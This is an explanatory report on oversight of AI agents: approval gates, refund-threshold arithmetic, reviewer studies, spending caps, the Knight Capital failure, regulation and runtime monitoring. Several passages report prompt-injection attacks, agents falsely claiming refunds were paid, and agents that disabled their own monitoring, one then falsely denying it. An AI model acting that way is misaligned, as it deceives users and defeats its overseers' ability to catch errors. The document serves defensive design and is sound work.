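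Microsoft's SRE Agent has less careful rules about which actions need approval. According to Microsoft, the agent in Review mode asks before changing Azure infrastructure, but it can send emails and post messages without approval unless an administrator adds another control. It therefore waits for approval before a restart, which a team can often recover from, but not before sending an email, which nobody can recall. The defaults are also easy to misread because the agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but each new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

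### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see which actions different rules would have sent for approval. The runs came from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what agents read. There were 1,209 ordinary runs and 949 with planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

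| Rule | Harmful actions sent for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Their gate caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple read/write rule, with only nine more approval requests. The whole difference came from how it treated web reading. Once an agent has read any data, the gate requires approval for every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such an action because the address an agent requests can contain private information. The result is good evidence for treating web access as a possible leak, but much weaker evidence about the value of the five reversibility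 classes, R0 to R4, since a plain web fetch is R0.

All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may be vulnerable to different attacks. The replay also shows only where the gate would have required approval, not whether reviewers would have refused. If reviewers refused 70% of harmful requests, the gate would have stopped about 20 of the 29 actions and the read/write rule about 13 of its 18. The gate also did not reduce the burden on reviewers. It would have sent them an average of about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without a request.

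### Where to set a refund threshold

For refunds, the simplest rule is to require approval above a certain amount. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *p* the share of refunds that are wrong, and *q* the share of wrong refunds that reviewers catch. Reviewing a refund of *R* pounds saves *p* × *q* × *R* on average, so the review pays for itself when

*R* > *c* / (*p* × *q*).

If each review costs £3, 2% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, reviews save more than they cost only for refunds above about £214, which is £3 / (0.02 × 0.7). On average, reviewing a £40 refund would save 56p and reviewing a £500 refund would save £7.

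This calculation assumes that the shop loses the full amount of every wrong refund it pays, and that large refunds are as likely to be wrong as small ones. It also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate at any size and workload, never reject a valid refund, and cause no costly delay. The threshold changes considerably when the figures do:

| Change to the starting figures | Review pays above about |
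|---|---|
| None | £214 |
| Reviewers catch every wrong refund | £150 |
| Reviewers catch only 14% of wrong refunds | £1,070 |
| Only 0.5% of refunds are wrong | £857 |
| The shop recovers half of what it wrongly pays | £429 |
| Reviewers also reject 2% of valid refunds, at a cost of £20 each | £242 |

Spending £3 to review a £40 refund would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught every error, because the average loss without review is only 80p. If 10% of the agent's decisions on late returns are wrong, reviewing them saves money on refunds above about £43. Because error rates differ between kinds of refund, the shop would do better with a separate threshold for each. The software should add up refunds on the same order, or two payments of £200 could avoid a review that one payment of £400 would trigger.

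The formula undervalues reviews when errors share a cause. A reviewer who catches one refund based on an outdated policy page may prevent dozens of similar errors. That is a reason to check a random sample of small refunds, even though most of those checks cost more than they save directly.

### Do approvers notice errors?

The 70% catch rate is the least certain figure in the calculation. Approval fatigue could lower it, because people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. So could automation complacency, which comes from trusting a system that is usually right. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about complacency. Sending fewer requests may reduce fatigue but does little about complacency, which could get worse as agents improve and reviewers see fewer mistakes.

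Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. High approval rates alone do not show that users are careless. If 98% of a shop's refund requests are correct, an ideal reviewer approves 98% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely, but people turn down plans for many reasons besides danger.

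Many users avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

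Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue so far, but the testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful if a mistake could have damaged their own files.

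Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better evidence helps reviewers. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

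The study had 80 volunteers, divided among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Valid requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
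| The same facts, linked into a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The linked statement did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Neither of the two fuller screens helped enough with violations that depended on several earlier steps. With each of them, people approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests.

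For a refund, a fuller approval screen would show the returns policy, the delivery date, earlier refunds on the order and the card that will receive the money. AWS would also include the agent's reasoning. IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, and Hossain and colleagues build their evidence only from recorded events. It seems safer to show the records first and the agent's explanation separately, labelled as such, so that the reviewer can see whether they agree.

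In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to review every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so reviewing fewer requests did not make people more careful.

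A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not establish why they approved more, and some members of this group were recruited later, and not at random. Not every approval was a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some people may have welcomed.

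Across the three studies, people refused between 14% and 76% of the requests they should have refused. The highest figures came from volunteers whose only task was to judge requests, half of which were harmful. Reviewers would probably do worse in a shop where only one refund in 50 is wrong. None of the studies tested staff who approve refunds, restarts or deployments as part of their job, so 70% is an optimistic first estimate for a shop that has not measured its own catch rate.

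### The case for automated review

Software might review an agent's actions better than people who approve almost everything. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a language model that reviews the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Anthropic says the reviewing model first makes a quick decision to allow or block any other action, and reasons more carefully only if it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

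In the study with 1,053 testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and it did no worse in long sessions. People caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues' system for Codex works similarly, and its sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

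Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a model did the grading.

Automated reviewers need not be language models. Hossain and colleagues tested software that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's restrictions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software could block actions, the share of attacks on one agent that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a slight negative effect on legitimate tasks.

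### The case for human approval

The strongest argument for keeping human approvers is that an automated reviewer often cannot determine what the user wanted. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change knows whether they meant it to overwrite the project's history. A shop manager may know about an unrecorded promise to a customer.

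Automated reviewers can also have consistent blind spots. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions. Many of these actions were file edits that bypassed the reviewing model. The test was designed to be hard and does not show how often this happens in normal use, but an attacker could look for such gaps, which are more predictable than a careless person's mistakes.

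False alarms can be a problem even when they are rare. The reviewer in Anthropic's earlier test blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would wrongly block about 40 out of 10,000 actions and correctly block about eight. A coding agent can usually find another way to do its task, but a customer can't get around a wrongly blocked refund, so a refund agent should pass blocked requests to a clerk instead of refusing them.

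Even Anthropic, which sells the automated reviewer and produced most of the evidence for it, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with its results, because the people in its study were clicking through dozens of routine requests, whereas an engineer who approves two deployments a day has time to read them. It is reasonable to let fixed rules and automated review handle routine actions, and to send people a small number of requests with good evidence. A trading agent that has to act within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a person, so it has to rely on limits set in advance.

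### Testing the reviewers

A company that relies on human approval should measure how well that approval works. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Both measures can be misleading. For example, a reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless, or the agent may have made no mistakes that week. A two-second approval of a £4,000 refund is a clearer sign of carelessness, because nobody could have read the evidence in that time.

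A better test is to plant requests that are known to be wrong, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving them has no effect. Suppose the shop plants 50 wrong refunds over a few months and its reviewers catch 35. The measured catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%, which would put the refund threshold between £185 and £268. If the reviewers caught only seven, the shop would be paying £3 a review for very little, and it should improve the evidence they see or send them fewer requests before trusting them with larger refunds.

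## Limits set in advance

Advance limits are caps and prohibitions that a firm sets once, before the agent runs, and that software enforces by blocking any action outside them. They are useful where individual approval is too slow, as with fast trades, or costs more than it saves, as with £40 refunds. They don't depend on anyone's attention, so they work as well on the thousandth refund as on the first. But someone has to foresee what could go wrong and choose sensible figures, and they don't stop mistakes that fall within the limits.

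### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for a refund agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per action | No refund above £100 | Any number of wrong £40 refunds |
| Cap per period | No more than £3,000 of refunds a day | Wrong refunds that fit within the total |
| Rate limit | No more than ten refunds a minute | Mistakes at a steady, permitted pace |
| Permitted targets | Pay only the card that paid for the order | A refund to the right card for a bad reason |
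| Restricted credential | A key that can make refunds but not payouts | Misuse of the refund permission |

Restricted credentials are the main way to apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. A firm can restrict a credential by task, environment and time. A key that works only on the test copy of a payment system can't move real money. PocketOS's token had no such restriction. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it in a file a month later. Expiry does little about mistakes the agent makes during those 15 minutes, so the key should also allow only the actions the task needs.

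### Many small refunds

Suppose the shop caps each refund at £100, and its agent starts approving every request for £40. Each refund is under the cap, so even with a rate limit of ten a minute, the shop could lose £24,000 in an hour. Lowering the cap to £50 would not stop these refunds, and lowering it to £30 would also block valid ones.

The shop needs a cap on the total paid to all customers over a period. With a cap of £3,000 a day, the agent could pay 75 refunds of £40, and the next would wait for a clerk. A cap per customer would stop one person from claiming repeatedly, but not an agent that misapplies the policy to everyone. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate £3,000 caps could pay out £30,000 a day.

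The software should count refunds in progress as well as completed ones. If the shop has paid £2,960 and 20 copies of the agent check the total at the same time, each finds that it can refund another £40, and together they bring the total to £3,760. To prevent this, the software can reserve each amount before paying it and release the reservation if the payment fails.

Suppose valid refunds average £2,000 a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily total varies) of £300. A daily cap of £2,900, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely interrupt normal business. But it would allow £900 of wrong refunds on an average day, or £27,000 over 30 days.

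A cap over a longer period can be proportionally tighter, because high and low days partly cancel out. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of a 30-day total is £300 × √30, or about £1,640. A cap three standard deviations above the expected £60,000 would be about £65,000, which leaves room for only about £5,000 of wrong refunds. The shop could use a daily cap to contain a sudden failure and a 30-day cap to contain a slow one. It would have to adjust both for Christmas or a product recall, when many customers want refunds at once.

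### The market access rule

Stock trading had limits like these before AI agents existed. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers, firms that trade for customers or for themselves, if they have direct access to exchanges or other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against one such firm, explains what the rule requires. Firms must have controls reasonably designed to stop the following before they reach the market:

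- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The firm must also document these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

Suppose a firm has a $10 million limit, $9.5 million in positions and $400,000 in unfilled orders. Its software should block a new order for $200,000, because filling all the orders could bring the firm's positions to $10.1 million. A check that counted only completed trades would let the order through. The check has to happen before the trade because a completed trade commits the firm to another party, and the firm may be able to offset it only at a worse price.

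### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg was originally designed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter this relied on and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

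On August 1, Knight received 212 customer orders that activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending new orders even after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The failure, which involved ordinary software and no AI, cost Knight more than $460 million.

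The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let most of them through, just as a £100 cap lets through £40 refunds. Knight had other limits, but they didn't stop the orders. One restricted how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which were for the opening auction and had reached Knight before the market opened. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch the main monitoring tool, which didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already.

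At a steady pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately. A firm-wide threshold would presumably have been much higher, but even one of $500 million would have taken effect in under four minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, Knight tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

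### What carries over to AI agents

Where a check takes place matters as much for agents as it did for Knight. Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS, so those controls checked 212 valid orders and none of the millions that SMARS then sent out. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls immediately before orders went to the market. For a refund agent, the equivalent place is the payment system or the software directly in front of it. A cap applied earlier might not catch a faulty harness that sends the same refund repeatedly.

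Other parts of the rule are harder to transfer. Every stock order has a price and a size that software can compare with the market, but emails and deployments have no comparable figures. A firm can cap how many servers a deployment reaches, but the number of servers doesn't measure how much harm the new code does on each one.

Knight's router also repeated a single mistake, but an agent that reaches a limit may look for another way to finish its task, such as making the payment with a different tool. Limits on agents should therefore apply to the result, such as the total refunded on an order, whichever tool the agent uses.

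The rule covers only brokers and dealers with market access. It would apply to orders that such a firm's AI agent sent to an exchange, but not to someone like Lobstar Wilde's developer, whose agent sent tokens from its own wallet.

### US guidance on agents in finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has not set separate limits for agents. *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and suggests that firms consider how to restrict what agents do, but gives no figures. Trading agents may still be uncommon among FINRA's members, which most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them.

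Guidance for banks is less settled. On April 17, 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on quantitative models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers and, under a footnote, banks' own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out.

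Hsu and colleagues wrote in September that the exclusion had created a vacuum in supervisory expectations. On November 4, one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled it with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners that uses the title term for AI. The framework suggests that banks state what an agent may do "in terms that can be tested", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Examiners may treat an agent's actions outside its approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

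According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider factors such as whether an action is reversible and how broad the agent's permissions are. The OCC's framework has four illustrative risk tiers but assigns no fixed controls to any of them, and it creates no new requirements. A broker must have controls to block orders that exceed a preset threshold, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a similar threshold for payments by a bank's agent. However, in October Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), that US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they could shut the agents down.

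### The control envelope

Hsu and colleagues call the full set of restrictions around an agent its control envelope. They list 55 controls in six layers: the model, its tools, the harness, the environment it runs in, the connections between agents, and any platform staff use to build agents. Most limits set in advance belong to the tool layer, which includes expiring credentials and caps on the value, number and speed of transactions. The harness can also limit the steps, time or money used in each session.

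On platforms where staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues want forbidden kinds of action to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". A shop that wants to rule out payouts this way should give its refund agent neither a payout tool nor a credential that permits payouts, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands could use the credential to send the request without the tool.

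An agent's prohibited actions should include changing its own limits. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is not allowed to merge or deploy code. It is also barred from changing branch protection (the rules on who can merge), altering the deployment pipeline or reading stored secrets. Otherwise it might be able to remove the restriction on merging and then merge its own code.

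A firm's claim about its envelope fails if a control appears in the documents but not in the running system. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed this test. Hsu and colleagues tell firms how to describe the envelope and check that it is real, but not how strict it should be. Even describing and checking it may be hard for a firm with old systems, which may be unable to list every tool its agent can reach.

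### Restarting one server at a time

Suppose ten servers run a shop's checkout, and seven can handle its busiest hour. The restart agent may restart only one server at a time, and has to wait until that server is working again before restarting another. If a restart takes two minutes, a mistaken one removes a tenth of the checkout's capacity for that time, and most customers wouldn't notice.

Repeated mistakes could do much more harm. If the agent mistakes a fault at the payment company for a server fault, it could restart all ten servers in 20 minutes and then repeat the round. If the servers keep baskets in memory, every customer would lose their basket. A cap of three restarts an hour would limit the damage. The shop also needs a list of permitted targets, because restarting a database that all ten servers share would stop the checkout completely but count as only one restart.

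The one-at-a-time rule also doesn't account for servers that are already down. If three have failed, restarting a healthy one leaves only six running, while restarting a failed one doesn't reduce capacity. A better rule would allow the agent to restart a healthy server only when at least eight are healthy. The software should also count restarts by engineers, who may be working on the same fault.

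Deployments can follow the same pattern. If Knight had removed the new code from one server and checked the orders leaving it before changing the other six, it might have seen that the change made things worse.

### When a limit blocks the right action

Tight limits can do harm in an emergency. Suppose a memory fault cripples all ten checkout servers at once. If the agent restarts one, that server receives most of the traffic and fails again before the next is ready. The agent should restart all ten together, but the limits forbid it. A trading cap might also block a sale that would reduce a dangerous position.

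Better limits can avoid some of these conflicts. Trading software could allow orders that shrink a position even when the firm is over its threshold. This works only if the firm knows what it holds, and Knight's staff could not quickly work out where their positions had come from. The shop could also set an emergency limit, such as one full restart when fewer than three servers are healthy. The count of healthy servers should come from a system the agent can't change, or the agent's mistaken diagnosis could trigger the emergency limit.

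In an emergency nobody foresaw, a person has to lift the limit, and waiting for them costs money. Suppose an outage costs £500 a minute, and four outages a year need a full restart that the limits block. Each minute that an engineer takes to respond then costs £2,000 a year. Suppose also that, without the limits, the agent would wrongly restart everything twice a year, at £15,000 each time. The limits then save £30,000 a year, so they are worth having if engineers respond within 15 minutes on average. If nobody is available overnight, the shop might do better with looser limits at night.

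The objection is much weaker for refunds, because most customers can wait until morning for a clerk. Whoever lifts a limit should use a separate credential that expires after the emergency, so the agent doesn't keep the wider permission.

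## Real-time monitoring and stopping

Limits set in advance don't prevent mistakes that stay within them. Real-time monitoring, watching an agent's actions and their effects while there is still time to intervene, can catch some of these. Tests before release can only predict how the agent will behave with real customers, and an auditor may not read the logs until weeks after a mistake, when the money has gone.

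The time available to intervene depends on the action. A shop may have days to cancel a refund before it settles, but nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. Actions that fast and harmful need a check before they run.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of why testing is not enough. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows each session from start to finish before restoring limited access.

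### Three levels to watch

The first level is the single tool call. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which studies what automated judges miss when given only an agent's final result, sets eight rules for a refund agent. For example, the agent must confirm the customer is eligible before moving any money, and must refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. Software can check both rules from the record of tool calls. Another rule, that the agent's reply may assert only what the records support, is harder to check because it requires interpreting the text.

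The second level of monitoring covers patterns across many calls. An agent can issue hundreds of refunds that each pass every rule but should have been refused, and only a count or a rate would reveal the problem. OpenAI similarly says that every step in a long session can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

The third level is the effect in the world, as recorded by a system the agent does not write to. This matters because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had taken an action, such as paying a refund, that the database had no record of. The share was 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the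 system. This suggests that independent checking helps, though Advani warns that one such domain is too few to be sure.

A refund agent's requests lead to entries in the payment company's ledger, but the agent cannot write or edit those entries, so the ledger is good evidence of what it paid. Other agents need different sources:

| Agent | Single call | Pattern over many calls | Effect, from a separate system |
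|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The amount differs from the one authorised | The share of requests granted rises | Payments in the payment company's ledger |
| Restart | The target server was healthy | The agent keeps restarting the same server | The share of customers' requests that succeed, measured from outside |
| Trading | The price is far from the market price | Orders arrive much faster than usual | Holdings and cash in the broker's records |
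| Deployment | The change has not passed its tests | The agent deploys repeated fixes for one fault | Completed purchases by customers using the new code |

The third level also has a gap, because the ledger shows that the shop paid the customer £45 but not whether it owed the money. Someone still has to check a sample of refunds against the policy.

### What late detection costs

Suppose a large retailer's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day at £45 each, and starts wrongly granting 20% of all requests. The retailer loses 2,000 × 0.2 × £45 = £18,000 a day, or £750 an hour. If nobody notices for three weeks, it loses £378,000.

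The retailer could notice the fault much sooner. Suppose the agent normally grants 60% of requests, so the fault raises the share to 80%. In a batch of 100 requests, chance moves the share by about five percentage points (one standard deviation), so a 20-point jump is very unlikely to be chance. If requests arrive evenly through the day, the retailer could detect the fault after about 72 minutes, having lost £900. A daily cap slightly above the usual £54,000 of refunds would also have limited the loss.

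This method needs a normal period to compare with. If the agent has been too generous since its first day, 80% will look normal. Checking 50 random decisions a day against the policy, which costs £150 at £3 a check, would reveal the problem because about ten would be wrong. Smaller faults take longer to find. If the agent wrongly grants only 1% of requests, the retailer loses £900 a day, and a sample of 50 contains no mistakes on about 60% of days.

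Meanwhile, customers may be happier than before. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, notes that a refund is better for the customer than a refusal. All four models it tested refused least often when instructed to be very helpful. Suppose customers give an average of 4.5 stars after a refund and 2 stars after a refusal. If the share of requests granted rises from 60% to 80%, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 4. According to a second-hand account from TinyFish, a software vendor, satisfaction scores did rise in the case of the out-of-policy refund agent, as one would expect. A retailer should therefore be suspicious if its ratings and refunds rise together.

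Automated checks can also all pass while something is wrong. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports that in one production agent system, a person reading the output as a user discovered about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. Failures in which the system turned an error into plausible text took between 13 hours and 60 days to find. Wu then built software to detect such text, which in a test recognised all six known failures but none of four new kinds. This is one person's account of one system, but it is a good reason for someone at the retailer to read a few of the agent's conversations every day.

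### False alarms and models used as monitors

People soon ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a language model caught about 55% of failing runs and raised false alarms on about 5% of healthy ones.

Suppose a retailer got the same rates on 2,000 refunds a day. On an ordinary day, with 20 wrong refunds, the monitor would give about 11 correct alarms and 103 false ones. If a clerk reviewed each flagged refund before payment, at £3 a review, the reviews would cost about £342. Clerks who caught 70% of the wrong refunds they saw would save about £345, so the monitor would barely pay for itself. It would be much more useful during a fault that made 400 of the refunds wrong, when it would give about 219 correct alarms and only 83 false ones.

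Fixed checks did better in Dubey's tests. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, and a later set of runs gave similar results. These checks work only where someone can specify the right calculation and the required calls, which is easier for refunds than for diagnosing a slow server.

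Dubey also tested lightweight statistical monitors that learn what normal runs look like. A monitor trained on one model's runs raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, and worked well only after recalibration. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate this kind of monitor.

Language models are especially poor at noticing false claims of success, and they tended to treat confident wording as a sign that the task was done. When Advani let each method flag the most suspicious 10% of conversations, even the best language models, which read the conversations without their closing messages, found only 13% of the false claims, barely more than random flagging would. A simple classifier based on word patterns found 72%, though half its flags were false alarms and it needs new examples for each type of business. The models Advani tested as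 judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

Anthropic's reviewing model for Claude Code did much better at catching dangerous commands, but the danger is often visible in the command itself. The conversation doesn't show whether a refund reached the customer, and checking the ledger is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

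In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, carried by The Pulse of NH, 2026) describes both cases. On October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it thought an earlier instruction not to send messages applied to them. In the other case, discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's link to its monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that OpenAI did not rank these among its most severe incidents. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

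Both agents were doing routine work, and both could change their own monitoring. An agent with no motive to disable a monitor may still do so by misreading its instructions, so its credentials should not let it edit alert rules, thresholds, logs or the monitor's code. This is hardest to ensure for deployment agents, because the programs they change often contain monitoring code. Measuring purchases through the payment company's records avoids the problem, because a deployment can't change those records.

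The monitor also needs to show that it is still running. If it sends a signal every minute, a second system can raise an alarm when the signal stops. This may not be enough, since software can run without doing its job. Wu's monitor had ten silent failures during development, and at one point its connection to the live system did nothing. Planting a known fault from time to time, such as a fake refund for the wrong amount, tests every step from detection to the person who gets the alert.

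### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker suspends an agent, or one of its tools, when a measured value crosses a limit. The retailer's breaker might stop refunds if the agent grants more than 75% of the last 100 requests. Unlike a cap, a breaker can respond to any measurement, including one from outside the agent. The agent or tool usually stays suspended until someone resets the breaker.

Any employee on duty should also be able to trigger the breaker by hand. An unnecessary stop delays about 83 requests an hour, which is annoying but easy to fix, while waiting for a manager during a real fault costs £750 an hour. Switching the agent back on should take more authority, because whoever does it needs to know the cause is gone. The agent can ask for a stop but should not be able to reset the breaker.

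Stopping the model is often not enough, because its earlier requests may still be waiting in a queue and other copies of the agent may still be running. Revoking the agent's credential at the payment system blocks new requests from every copy. The people cleaning up then need a separate credential to look up or cancel the agent's payments.

A complete stop is also not the only option. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design in which one component judges what an agent intends to do and four existing kinds of control (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce the decision. It can intervene in six ways:

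| Intervention | What it does | Example for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition is resolved | Hold refunds while staff check the returns policy page |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority | Ask a clerk about a late return |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Allow order lookups but no payments |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it runs | Change a £450 refund to the £45 the customer paid |
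| Defer | Waits for a specified event, up to a deadline | Pay once the courier confirms the return |
| Rollback | Goes back to a checkpoint and compensates for later actions | Cancel unsettled refunds made since the fault began |

Narrowing is probably the most useful of these for a refund agent, because customers can still get answers while payments wait. Modifying is riskier, because if the agent has already promised the customer £450, a corrected payment will break that promise. Tallam tested the decision-making software but not the full design with a live agent, so the list provides useful terms for the interventions but not yet evidence that they work.

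Tallam also identifies seven points at which software can intervene, from forming a plan to recording the result. The most important is the fifth, "action commit", when a tool call leaves the system. The software can discard a refund before that point, but afterwards stopping the agent doesn't stop the payment, and someone may have to compensate for it.

A breaker will usually stop some work partway through, so the software should save each request, its idempotency key and the agent's state before sending anything. Staff can then discard refunds the harness never sent, leave confirmed ones for review, and look up the rest in the ledger before anyone retries them.

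Work that has had no outside effect is much easier to repair. Dubey rewound runs that had raised an alarm to the last step where the agent gathered facts, then reran them from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. The alarms came before the agent delivered its answer, so there was nothing to undo.

### A safe state for each agent

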